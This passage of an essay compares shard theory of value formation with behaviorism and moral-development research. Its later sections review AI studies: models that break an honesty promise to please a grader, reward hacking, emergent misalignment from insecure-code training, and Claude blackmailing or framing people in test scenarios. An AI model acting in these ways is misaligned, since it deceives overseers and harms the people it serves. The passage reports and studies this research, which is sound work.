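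Several shards can be active at once, and Pope and Turner compare their interaction to bidding. Each active shard makes some plans more likely and others less, according to what led to reward in the past. Suppose a boy wants juice from the kitchen but also likes being near his mother, who is in the garden. The juice shard favors going to the kitchen, and the shard formed by his mother's company favors going to the garden. Both favor asking her to come in and pour him some juice. Crockett's three systems combine their votes in a similar way, but she divided them by how they learn, whereas shards differ in what they favor.

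A shard has little influence when nothing in the situation activates it. Udell uses this to explain why some people avoid bars for weeks and then drink heavily when somebody puts a glass in front of them. He also describes larger shards as negotiating and even scheming against one another, a metaphor for circuits that affect the same decisions.

### Why a learner need not want reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued that training someone with reward does not necessarily make them seek reward. He defined a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. Such an agent would rather receive the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza.

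His argument depends on how reward enters the learning process. In a common way of training AI systems, called policy gradient, the change to the system after an act is roughly

learning rate × reward × the adjustment that would make the act more likely.

Here reward only multiplies the adjustment. A larger reward makes the adjustment bigger, and a negative one reverses it. The rule doesn't require the system to observe the reward, have a concept of it or predict it. Turner compares reward to a chisel, which shapes a statue without being part of it.

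A baby begins to reach for juice long before it could have any idea of reward. Suppose that, years later, the child learns that pressing a button could stimulate the brain's reward circuits directly. The juice shard, the learned influence that steers the child toward juice, gives that plan no support because the plan doesn't involve juice. Udell makes the same point about heroin. Most adults know that it strongly activates the reward system, and they avoid it partly because they expect that taking it would change what they care about.

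Reinforcement need not make a child value the reward itself, but it can. A girl who thinks about her pocket money whenever she washes the dishes will, by the same mechanism, form a shard for pocket money and may not care whether the dishes are clean. In 2023 Turner added a note that his essay concerns model-free policy-gradient training. This limits how far the argument applies to people, who also seem to make plans by predicting how rewarding the results will be.

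### Two children who share

Anna and Leo are both four, and each has a toy digger that another child wants. Anna notices her father watching and hands hers over. Leo's father is in the room too, but Leo is thinking about his friend Sam and hands his over to make Sam happy. Both fathers say, "Good sharing!"

Under Bush and Mosteller's rule, the praise has the same effect on both children. If each began with a 0.30 chance of sharing and *c* is 0.2, the praise raises that chance to 0.44, and a second round raises it to 0.55.

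According to shard theory, the praise strengthens different computations in each child. Anna's decision came from something like "Dad is watching, so hand it over", and Leo's from something like "Sam will be pleased if I hand it over". Credit assignment mostly strengthens the computation that led to the act, but it also slightly strengthens anything else that was active, such as Leo's awareness of his father. Suppose each round of praise adds 2 to the main computation and 0.5 to the other. After five rounds, Anna's computation for sharing when a parent is watching has a strength of 10, and her computation for sharing to please a friend has a strength of 2.5. Leo's strengths are the reverse. Suppose also that each child's wish to keep the digger has a strength of 5.

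| Situation | Anna | Leo |
|---|---|---|
| A friend wants the digger and no adult is there | 2.5 against 5, so she keeps it | 10 against 5, so he shares |
| A parent is watching and the other child is no friend | 10 against 5, so she shares | 2.5 against 5, so he keeps it |

The numbers are invented, and a shard would not have one fixed strength, but the example shows how the same act and the same praise could leave one child generous to friends in private and the other generous only in front of adults. Kochanska's distinction between children who cooperate eagerly and those who need a parent standing by may partly reflect such a difference.

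Leo also gets a reward that Anna may not notice. CHAI's summary gives a friend's smile as an example of an event that triggers reward. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, and over time those thoughts form a "friendship" shard. Sam's smile can go on strengthening Leo's sharing after Leo's father stops commenting, while Anna's father has to keep watching for her to keep sharing.

As with the two boys who handed over a truck, a behaviorist can say that different cues control the children's sharing, and can add that Sam's smile is a reinforcer. The two theories differ more clearly about what the children will do in a new situation. Suppose Sam gets tired of the digger and wants to go on the swing. If Leo has only a habit of handing over toys when Sam is near, he should keep offering the digger for a while, like the rat that presses the lever when it is no longer hungry. If he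 has a friendship shard that works through his world model, he should put the digger down and offer Sam the swing, even if nobody has ever praised him for giving up a turn on it.

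## Which objections shard theory answers and which it inherits

Shard theory resembles behaviorism enough that the old objections may apply to it too. Udell's summary, *Shard Theory*, describes it as a program for relating "reinforcement schedules," which Skinner studied, to the values a learner ends up with. But Pope and Turner also gave the learner a world model and let reward act on thoughts as well as movements. These additions help with some objections much more than with others.

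### What the child makes of a reward

Kohlberg objected that the effect of a punishment depends on what the child thinks it shows. Credit assignment partly answers this objection, since the same "well done" can teach different things to children who are thinking different thoughts, as with Anna and Leo. Skinner treated a child's reasons as explanatory fictions, but in shard theory reward acts partly on those reasons.

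This is less than Kohlberg needed, however. He told children a story about a boy who looks after his baby brother and gets spanked anyway, and most seven-year-olds said the boy was good. According to shard theory, if this happened to a real boy, the spanking would weaken the thoughts that led him to watch the baby. He would also improve his world model and expect his mother to hit him without asking what he had done. But from this he would learn only that the spanking was unexpected, and the theory does not explain how he comes to think it was unfair.

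Credit assignment also only partly explains why promised prizes put children off drawing. The certificate should strengthen "draw to get the certificate" in children who expected it, and "draw because it's fun" in those who got it as a surprise. This fits the difference in how much the two groups later drew. But the expected certificate should not have reduced the first group's earlier enjoyment, yet these children drew only about half as much as children who had never received a prize. Pope and Turner suggest that a shard can also work against plans that lack what it favors. If so, the pens might activate a certificate shard, which would then count against drawing because no certificate was on offer. However, a single session of drawing seems too little to form such a strong influence.

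Overall, shard theory handles this objection better than any earlier reinforcement theory. But nobody can observe which of a child's thoughts a reward has strengthened, so a theorist usually has to guess from what the child does later.

### Imitation, culture and moral argument

Shard theory has a fairly good answer to the objection that children learn without reward. A child can learn from a film how an adult hits a Bobo doll, because predicting what happens next improves the child's world model even without a reward. Whether the child then hits the doll depends on the child's values. This is close to Bandura's distinction between what children learn and what they do.

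Shard theory has more trouble explaining how example changes values. In Bandura and McDonald's experiment, a woman's example changed children's judgments and praise added nothing. Pope and Turner acknowledge that their account skips imitation, culture and moral philosophy, which are much of what Bandura and Kohlberg thought reinforcement could not explain. A shard theorist could suppose that children have often been rewarded for copying adults and so have developed a shard for copying. But this repeats the "generalized imitation" reply, which does not explain how children choose whom to copy.

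Shard theory may help explain the order of moral development. In its juice pouch example, a baby cannot look for juice behind itself until it can keep track of things it does not see. Similarly, a child may have to understand what a group is before caring about the group's rules. Commons and Miller made much the same argument about complex tasks. If this argument is right, though, the child's growing understanding explains the order, and reward explains only why the child comes to value some of the things it understands and not others. Pope and Turner have not worked out this argument for Kohlberg's stages.

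Pope and Turner hope to explain moral reflection as deliberation among shards. But they also describe most shards as optimizers only in the sense that a bacterium or a thermostat is one. It is hard to see how shards that simple could follow an argument about fairness, so the world model would have to do most of the reasoning. Shard theory can explain why a girl sits with a boy her classmates torment, but it cannot show that she ought to. Skinner had the same difficulty and made it worse by defining "good" as what reinforces people. Pope and Turner describe how values form, so they do not need that definition.

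### Obedience in Milgram's laboratory

Hartshorne and May found that children's honesty depends heavily on the situation. Shard theory would predict this, since shards are active in situations like those that formed them. A boy may have a strong shard for honesty when his mother asks him a question and a weak one when he marks his own arithmetic.

Pope and Turner suggest that people obeyed cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat in Milgram's experiments because, for most people, doing what teachers and doctors said had turned out well for years. A blue painting or a dog in the room would not have had the same effect. The learner sat in another room, so the volunteers could not see his pain. Seeing it would have activated whatever makes them unwilling to hurt people.

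Milgram's later variations fit this reading. In the basic experiment, 65 percent of volunteers went on to the highest shock. About 40 percent did when the learner sat in the same room, and about 20 percent when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone. But Milgram published these results long before anyone proposed shard theory, so the theory did not predict them. Many other theories would also imply that people obey less when the authority is far away.

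Kohlberg wanted to know instead which people refuse. His figures, which are doubtful, suggest that principled subjects refused much more often than the rest. If they did, a moral interview can identify in advance some of the people who will refuse. A shard theorist could say that those people had been rewarded differently in the past, perhaps for standing up to adults, but would need a way to measure those rewards before the experiment. So shard theory better explains why the situation matters, but Kohlberg at least tried to explain why people in the same situation behave differently.

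### The sunflower example

Chomsky objected that behaviorists explained conduct by rewards nobody had recorded. Shard theory faces the same objection, because one can invent a shard for anything a person does. Pope and Turner replied with a made-up claim that people become more timid when tall sunflowers surround them. They found no past rewards that could produce this effect, since people near sunflowers have mostly enjoyed looking at them. The theory therefore does not explain everything equally well.

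This is a fair reply to the charge that the theory is empty, but the example is an easy one. Skinner could have rejected the claim on the same grounds, and anyone would find it odd without a theory of values. The example also concerns people in general, whose experience we can reasonably guess. If a particular man were timid near sunflowers, a shard theorist could easily suppose that a bee had stung him in a sunflower field as a child.

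A more demanding test would use a plausible claim that might be false, for example that children praised for honesty in arithmetic will also be honest in party games. Shard theorists could predict this if the children think of both as telling the truth, and predict the opposite if they don't. Critics of generalization had already pointed out that predicting the result requires finding out beforehand how the children see the two situations.

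When a reader asked for testable predictions, a proponent of shard theory replied that the theory as a whole is difficult to test by experiment, because a person's shards depend sensitively on that person's past, and that it would be better to test its assumptions. For instance, the theory's reasoning would fail if the brain did not learn by reinforcement. Another assumption, that genes do not specify most of the circuits in the cortex, was soon challenged.

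### Miller's critique

In October 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that shard theory brings back the "blank slate", the idea that nearly everything in the mind comes from experience. He knew that Pope and Turner accepted some inborn rewards. The behaviorists had accepted them too, including babies' liking for sugar. Miller objected that Pope and Turner gave genes too small a role beyond supplying a few crude rewards.

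Miller relied on behavior genetics, the study of how genetic differences contribute to differences in behavior. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation within a population that is associated with genetic differences between its members. Miller cited a 2015 meta-analysis of twin studies that covered 17,804 traits and over 14 million twin pairs and found an average heritability of 0.49. He also listed studies that found some heritability in empathy, sensitivity to justice, attitudes toward dishonesty and juvenile delinquency.

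Researchers usually estimate heritability by comparing identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who on average share half of the genes that vary between people. In the simplest version, suppose that the scores of identical twins correlate at 0.50 and those of fraternal twins at 0.25. Then

- genes account for 2 × (0.50 − 0.25), or 50 percent of the variation;
- the family environment that twins share accounts for (2 × 0.25) − 0.50, or none of it;
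- everything else, including luck and errors of measurement, accounts for the remaining 50 percent.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes reports in *Heritability* that studies of adults in developed countries usually get roughly this result. The calculation assumes, among other things, that genes have the same effect in every kind of family and that parents don't treat twins more alike because they know they are identical. Byrnes thinks tests generally support the second assumption, but he considers the effects of combinations of genes, which the simple version leaves out, very important.

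Miller also pointed out that heritability often rises with age. He put the heritability of general intelligence at about 20 percent in infancy and 80 percent in adulthood, and he cited a study in which the heritability of kind and helpful behavior rose between the ages of two and seven. He thought shard theory implied the opposite, because if genes set up the rewards before birth and experience did the rest, genes should matter less as children accumulate experience.

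The charge surprised Pope. His rough guess was that genes explain about half the variation in a typical trait, including values. He described shard theory as an account of how genes can affect values, one that rules out only extreme genetic determinism. Turner gave the example of mathematical ability, which is probably heritable although our ancestors were hardly selected for doing algebra. Genes could affect it by changing how some part of the brain learns. He also saw no reason inborn rewards could not differ between the sexes or change with age.

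Turner's main argument was that genes probably can't build a circuit that becomes active only when someone thinks about death. Each person learns the idea of death separately, so different people's brains probably represent it in different places. Miller answered that nobody understands in detail how genes build a hand or an immune system either, so our failure to imagine how they could do something is poor evidence that they can't. He also argued that jumping spiders' extra eyes, which detect predators behind them, amount to an inherited fear of death.

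The heritability figures do not refute shard theory, and *Heritability* explains why with two examples. Genes give nearly everyone two arms, but the heritability of arm number is low because most of the differences between people come from accidents. Divorce is heritable, although there is no gene for getting divorced, because genes affect personality and looks, which affect marriages. Genes can affect honesty just as indirectly, for example by making one child more anxious than another about being caught.

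Shard theory is also compatible with heritability rising with age. Byrnes imagines a girl whose inborn rewards would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her, but who never hears any during her sheltered childhood. As an adult she meets more people and ideas, so she is more likely to find the ones that suit her. If most people gradually discover what their inborn rewards favor, genetic differences should matter more as they get older.

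Miller makes a stronger objection when he says that the learning process itself has inherited biases. He mentioned Garcia's rats, which connect illness with a taste from hours earlier. The rats could not learn this if credit went only to whatever the brain had computed in the past 30 seconds, as Udell suggested. The theory therefore needs special rules for some kinds of learning. It may also need richer inborn rewards, because CHAI's example of the friend's smile assumes that a smile is already rewarding. The more of these additions a shard theorist accepts, the less reinforcement alone explains which values children form. Turner conceded that he would put less weight on the essays' account if the assumption about the cortex were false, although he did not think the account of how reward works strictly depended on it.

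### Parents do not control the reward

Byrnes accepts that adults' personalities depend a good deal on their genes and very little on how their parents raised them, leaving aside abuse and neglect. He also believes that people's goals develop through reinforcement learning during their lives. Many people think these beliefs conflict because they associate reinforcement with behaviorists. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, he argues that reinforcement learning implies behaviorism only if one adds two doubtful assumptions.

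One assumption is that people keep for life whatever they learned as children. Byrnes accepts that this happens with regional accents and some phobias, but he thinks most people keep learning as they change jobs, friends and homes. American adults' attitudes to gay marriage, for example, changed greatly. If learning continues, a habit a child acquired to please a parent may disappear once the parent is no longer around, as Skinner's principle of extinction would suggest.

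The other assumption is that parents control a child's rewards. On Byrnes's account, a reward is a signal inside the child's brain, and praise affects it only indirectly. He compares a parent's praise with the reward of a child who simply enjoys defiant thoughts:

| | The child's enjoyment of defiance | A parent's praise |
|---|---|---|
| What it strengthens | The defiant thought itself | Whatever the child was thinking, possibly about getting away with something |
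| Is it always rewarding? | Yes | No, and the child may even dislike it |
| How often it might happen | 3,000 times a day | A few times a day |

The frequencies are illustrations, but the general point seems right. Parents cannot see their children's thoughts, so they cannot reward obedient ones or punish rebellious ones. This also helps explain why researchers had such trouble finding parental practices that reliably produce a conscience.

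The argument weakens Watson's position more than Skinner's. To train any healthy infant to be a doctor or a thief, Watson would have needed to control what the infant found rewarding, not just the infant's surroundings. Skinner knew that a scolding could reward a child who wanted attention, so he could have agreed that some children find defiance more reinforcing than praise.

However, if we follow Byrnes and explain a boy's defiance by saying that his brain rewards it, Chomsky's complaint applies again. Byrnes writes that nobody yet knows what kind of inborn reward could make defiant thoughts enjoyable, so for now the explanation is a promising guess.

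The conclusion that parents have little lasting influence also has limits. Twin and adoption studies mostly measure adults' traits, and Byrnes accepts that parents affect what children believe and do during childhood. Kochanska's findings about conscience in four-year-olds could therefore be correct even if much of the effect later fades. Studies within a single culture also do not measure what that culture teaches, because everyone in them has learned it.

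### The same act with a different stated reason

Researchers cannot give two identical children different histories of reward, but they can do something similar with two copies of a language model, a program that has learned to predict text. They can give both copies further training, called fine-tuning, that differs in one respect. Such experiments can test whether training teaches a learner more than the acts it performed.

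In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws that users had not asked for. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that the models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on subjects unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Models trained on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did models trained on insecure code that came with a harmless educational purpose. The training therefore seems to have taught something like "harm the user" in one case and "help with a lesson" in the other, although the code was insecure in both.

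If the result is right, it is a problem for Bush and Mosteller's rule, which would treat both models alike. Shard theory can explain it, since the training would strengthen different computations depending on what the request led the model to represent.

Later studies make the contrast look less clear. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), models trained on plain insecure code were not consistently rated more misaligned than models trained on it with the educational purpose. The paper cites an earlier study in which the educational version did less harm but still left the model worse than before. It also cites an attempt to reproduce the effect in 12 models with publicly available parameters, which succeeded consistently in only two, both among the largest. The stated purpose therefore seems to matter in some models, but how much is uncertain.

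These models also learned from written examples, without rewards. Under the policy-gradient rule that Turner discussed, though, a reward of 1 for an act adjusts the model in the same way as a written example of that act. Still, in reinforcement learning the model produces the act itself, whereas these models learned from examples that somebody else supplied, which makes them more like the children who imitated others in Bandura's experiments than like Skinner's pigeons.

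Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a study in November 2025 on reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by cheating, for example by making a program pass its tests without doing the job. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that this and another 2025 study showed that training on open reward hacking made models behave worse in situations unlike the training. It also reports that this is partly prevented by "inoculation prompting", in which researchers tell the model during training that the normally unwanted behavior is what they are asking for. The model can then earn the same reward for the same act without treating it as a violation of what people want.

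A parent does something similar by saying "let's play a game where we try to trick each other". A child who bluffs in the game is practicing deception with permission, and we don't usually worry that this will make the child a liar. But permission may not entirely solve the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment, which appears only when something in the context triggers it.

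### Learning to please the grader

Turner argued that training with reward need not make a learner seek reward, and a well-known example supports him. Researchers rewarded an AI system for collecting a coin in a video game. Because the coin had usually been on the right, the system learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin or the reward.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether this remains true of much more capable systems. They used checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of the model on invented documents instead of telling it what its grader wanted. Some documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and others described the reverse. They then put each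 copy in a situation where it had promised to be honest and could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points early in training to 78 points late in training. There was a similar trend on average across 14 coding tests with less serious choices, such as which style of code to write. When the researchers applied the method to a different model trained in reward hacking, its behavior shifted 86 points toward the grader's supposed preferences, compared with 33 points for the ordinary version.

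A model that does what its developers want and one that tries to please its grader behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers could tell them apart by changing only the model's beliefs about the grader. But some models recognized similar tests and adjusted their answers, and the results concern versions of o3 that OpenAI had not given safety training. These results show that reinforcement can produce a learner that pursues the grader's approval, but not that it always does.

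This does not contradict Turner's main argument. Højmark and colleagues accept his point that a model can act in ways that earn high reward without representing reward. Shard theory also explains how the tendency could grow. If working out what the grader wants helps with many different tasks, credit assignment will strengthen it more often than any skill that helps with only one. But the result is a reason not to be reassured by the theory, since a capable learner that understands how people score it may learn to care about the score.

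The late checkpoint's behavior also changed without any new reward for honesty or dishonesty. It changed because the checkpoint's beliefs had changed, as Brewer said happens with people when an experimenter tells them the shocks are over. Punishment and praise could make a child behave well in the same way, and the good behavior would then depend on what the child thinks the adults want. Something like this may explain why some of Kochanska's children tidied up only while their mothers kept up the pressure.

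### Teaching reasons instead of acts

Kohlberg and Hoffman thought that rewarding good acts is not enough and that children need reasons. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, addresses the same question for AI systems. Its tests resemble the old experiments on resistance to temptation. The researchers give a model that has a goal the chance to reach it by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things in 22 percent of cases on average.

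The researchers then fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 examples of the assistant resisting the temptation in situations very like the test. Its rate of misconduct fell only to 15 percent. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Examples without reasons therefore reduced misconduct less than half as much as examples with them.

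Kutasov and colleagues got equally good results from a much smaller set of conversations, in which a user has an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. These conversations are surprisingly similar to Kohlberg's classroom discussions of Heinz. The model's own conduct improved even though it never practiced resisting temptation. When the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the principles Anthropic had set for it, the misconduct rate was 19 percent. Training directly on situations like the test also did not improve the model's behavior in broader audits.

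Anthropic's explanation is that examples of good conduct do not settle which lesson to draw from them. A child who sees an adult hand back extra change has the same problem, and might conclude that people should be honest, that they should be polite to shopkeepers, or that the coins were not worth keeping. In a related method Anthropic describes, researchers first train the model on documents that explain the intended principles, then on examples.

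*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) reports an independent test of a much simpler behavior. The researchers trained a small language model to put its final answers to mathematics questions in a box. On other subjects, the model then boxed only 10.3 percent of its answers. When each training answer began with the sentence "I always put my final answer in a box", it boxed 94.5 percent. The habit spread just as widely when the researchers did not train the model on the boxed part itself.

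This supports the idea that stating a general rule helps a habit spread, but a control result complicates it. When De la Fuente and Conmy replaced the rule with a neutral sentence stating only that the question came from a larger set of problems, the model still boxed 62.5 percent of its answers outside mathematics, and they could not explain why. Some of the benefit of adding reasons may therefore not depend on their content. "I always box my answers" is also barely a reason, since it states a policy without justifying it.

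In a separate experiment, De la Fuente and Conmy also found that later training on harmless material could erase good conduct a model had learned from reasoned examples, while leaving its other abilities intact. Giving reasons may make a lesson apply more widely without making it permanent. Among LeFurgy and Woloshin's students, changes toward mature judgment lasted better than changes toward strict rules, but nobody has shown the same in models.

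Reward can also teach behavior that generalizes, if researchers reward the right thing. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that models rewarded directly for beneficial traits behaved better on subjects and tests outside their training. This fits Skinner's view that an operant is a whole class of acts. The result also suggests that the contrast between reward and reasons is too simple, and that much depends on whether the training covers an isolated act or a general way of behaving.

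### How far this applies to children

These models differ from children most in what they know before the training begins. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of text, including countless descriptions of honest people, criminals and teachers. When researchers add an educational purpose to some insecure code, the model already has an idea of a teacher that this purpose can evoke. Kutasov and colleagues attribute much of Claude's misconduct to expectations it had formed from such text, perhaps partly from science fiction about bad machines, and they found that training on stories about admirable AI systems reduced the misconduct. A two-year-old has no comparable store of examples. The results may therefore apply better to ten-year-olds, who have heard many stories and can follow an argument, than to toddlers.

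Children also have rewards and feelings that do not depend on training. Leo finds Sam's smile rewarding, and a child who has pushed someone off a swing may be upset by the crying. Researchers supply all the rewards a language model receives, so Byrnes's argument that parents do not control the reward does not apply to language models. If explanations work on children by directing their attention to a feeling they already have, as Hoffman thought, they must work on language models for a different reason. Similar results would not show that children and models learn in the same way.

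In these experiments, unlike in nearly all psychological research with children, the researchers know exactly which examples and rewards they gave during fine-tuning, so they do not have to invent a history to explain the result. They can therefore show that a learning system can take different lessons from the same act when its stated purpose changes, and that good conduct taught by example may generalize poorly without an explanation. Behaviorists who said that a child's reasons could make no difference to what reinforcement teaches were wrong about learning systems in general. Only studies of children can show whether a particular child's reasons do make a difference, and Parke's and Kuczynski's experiments remain better evidence on that than any research on language models.
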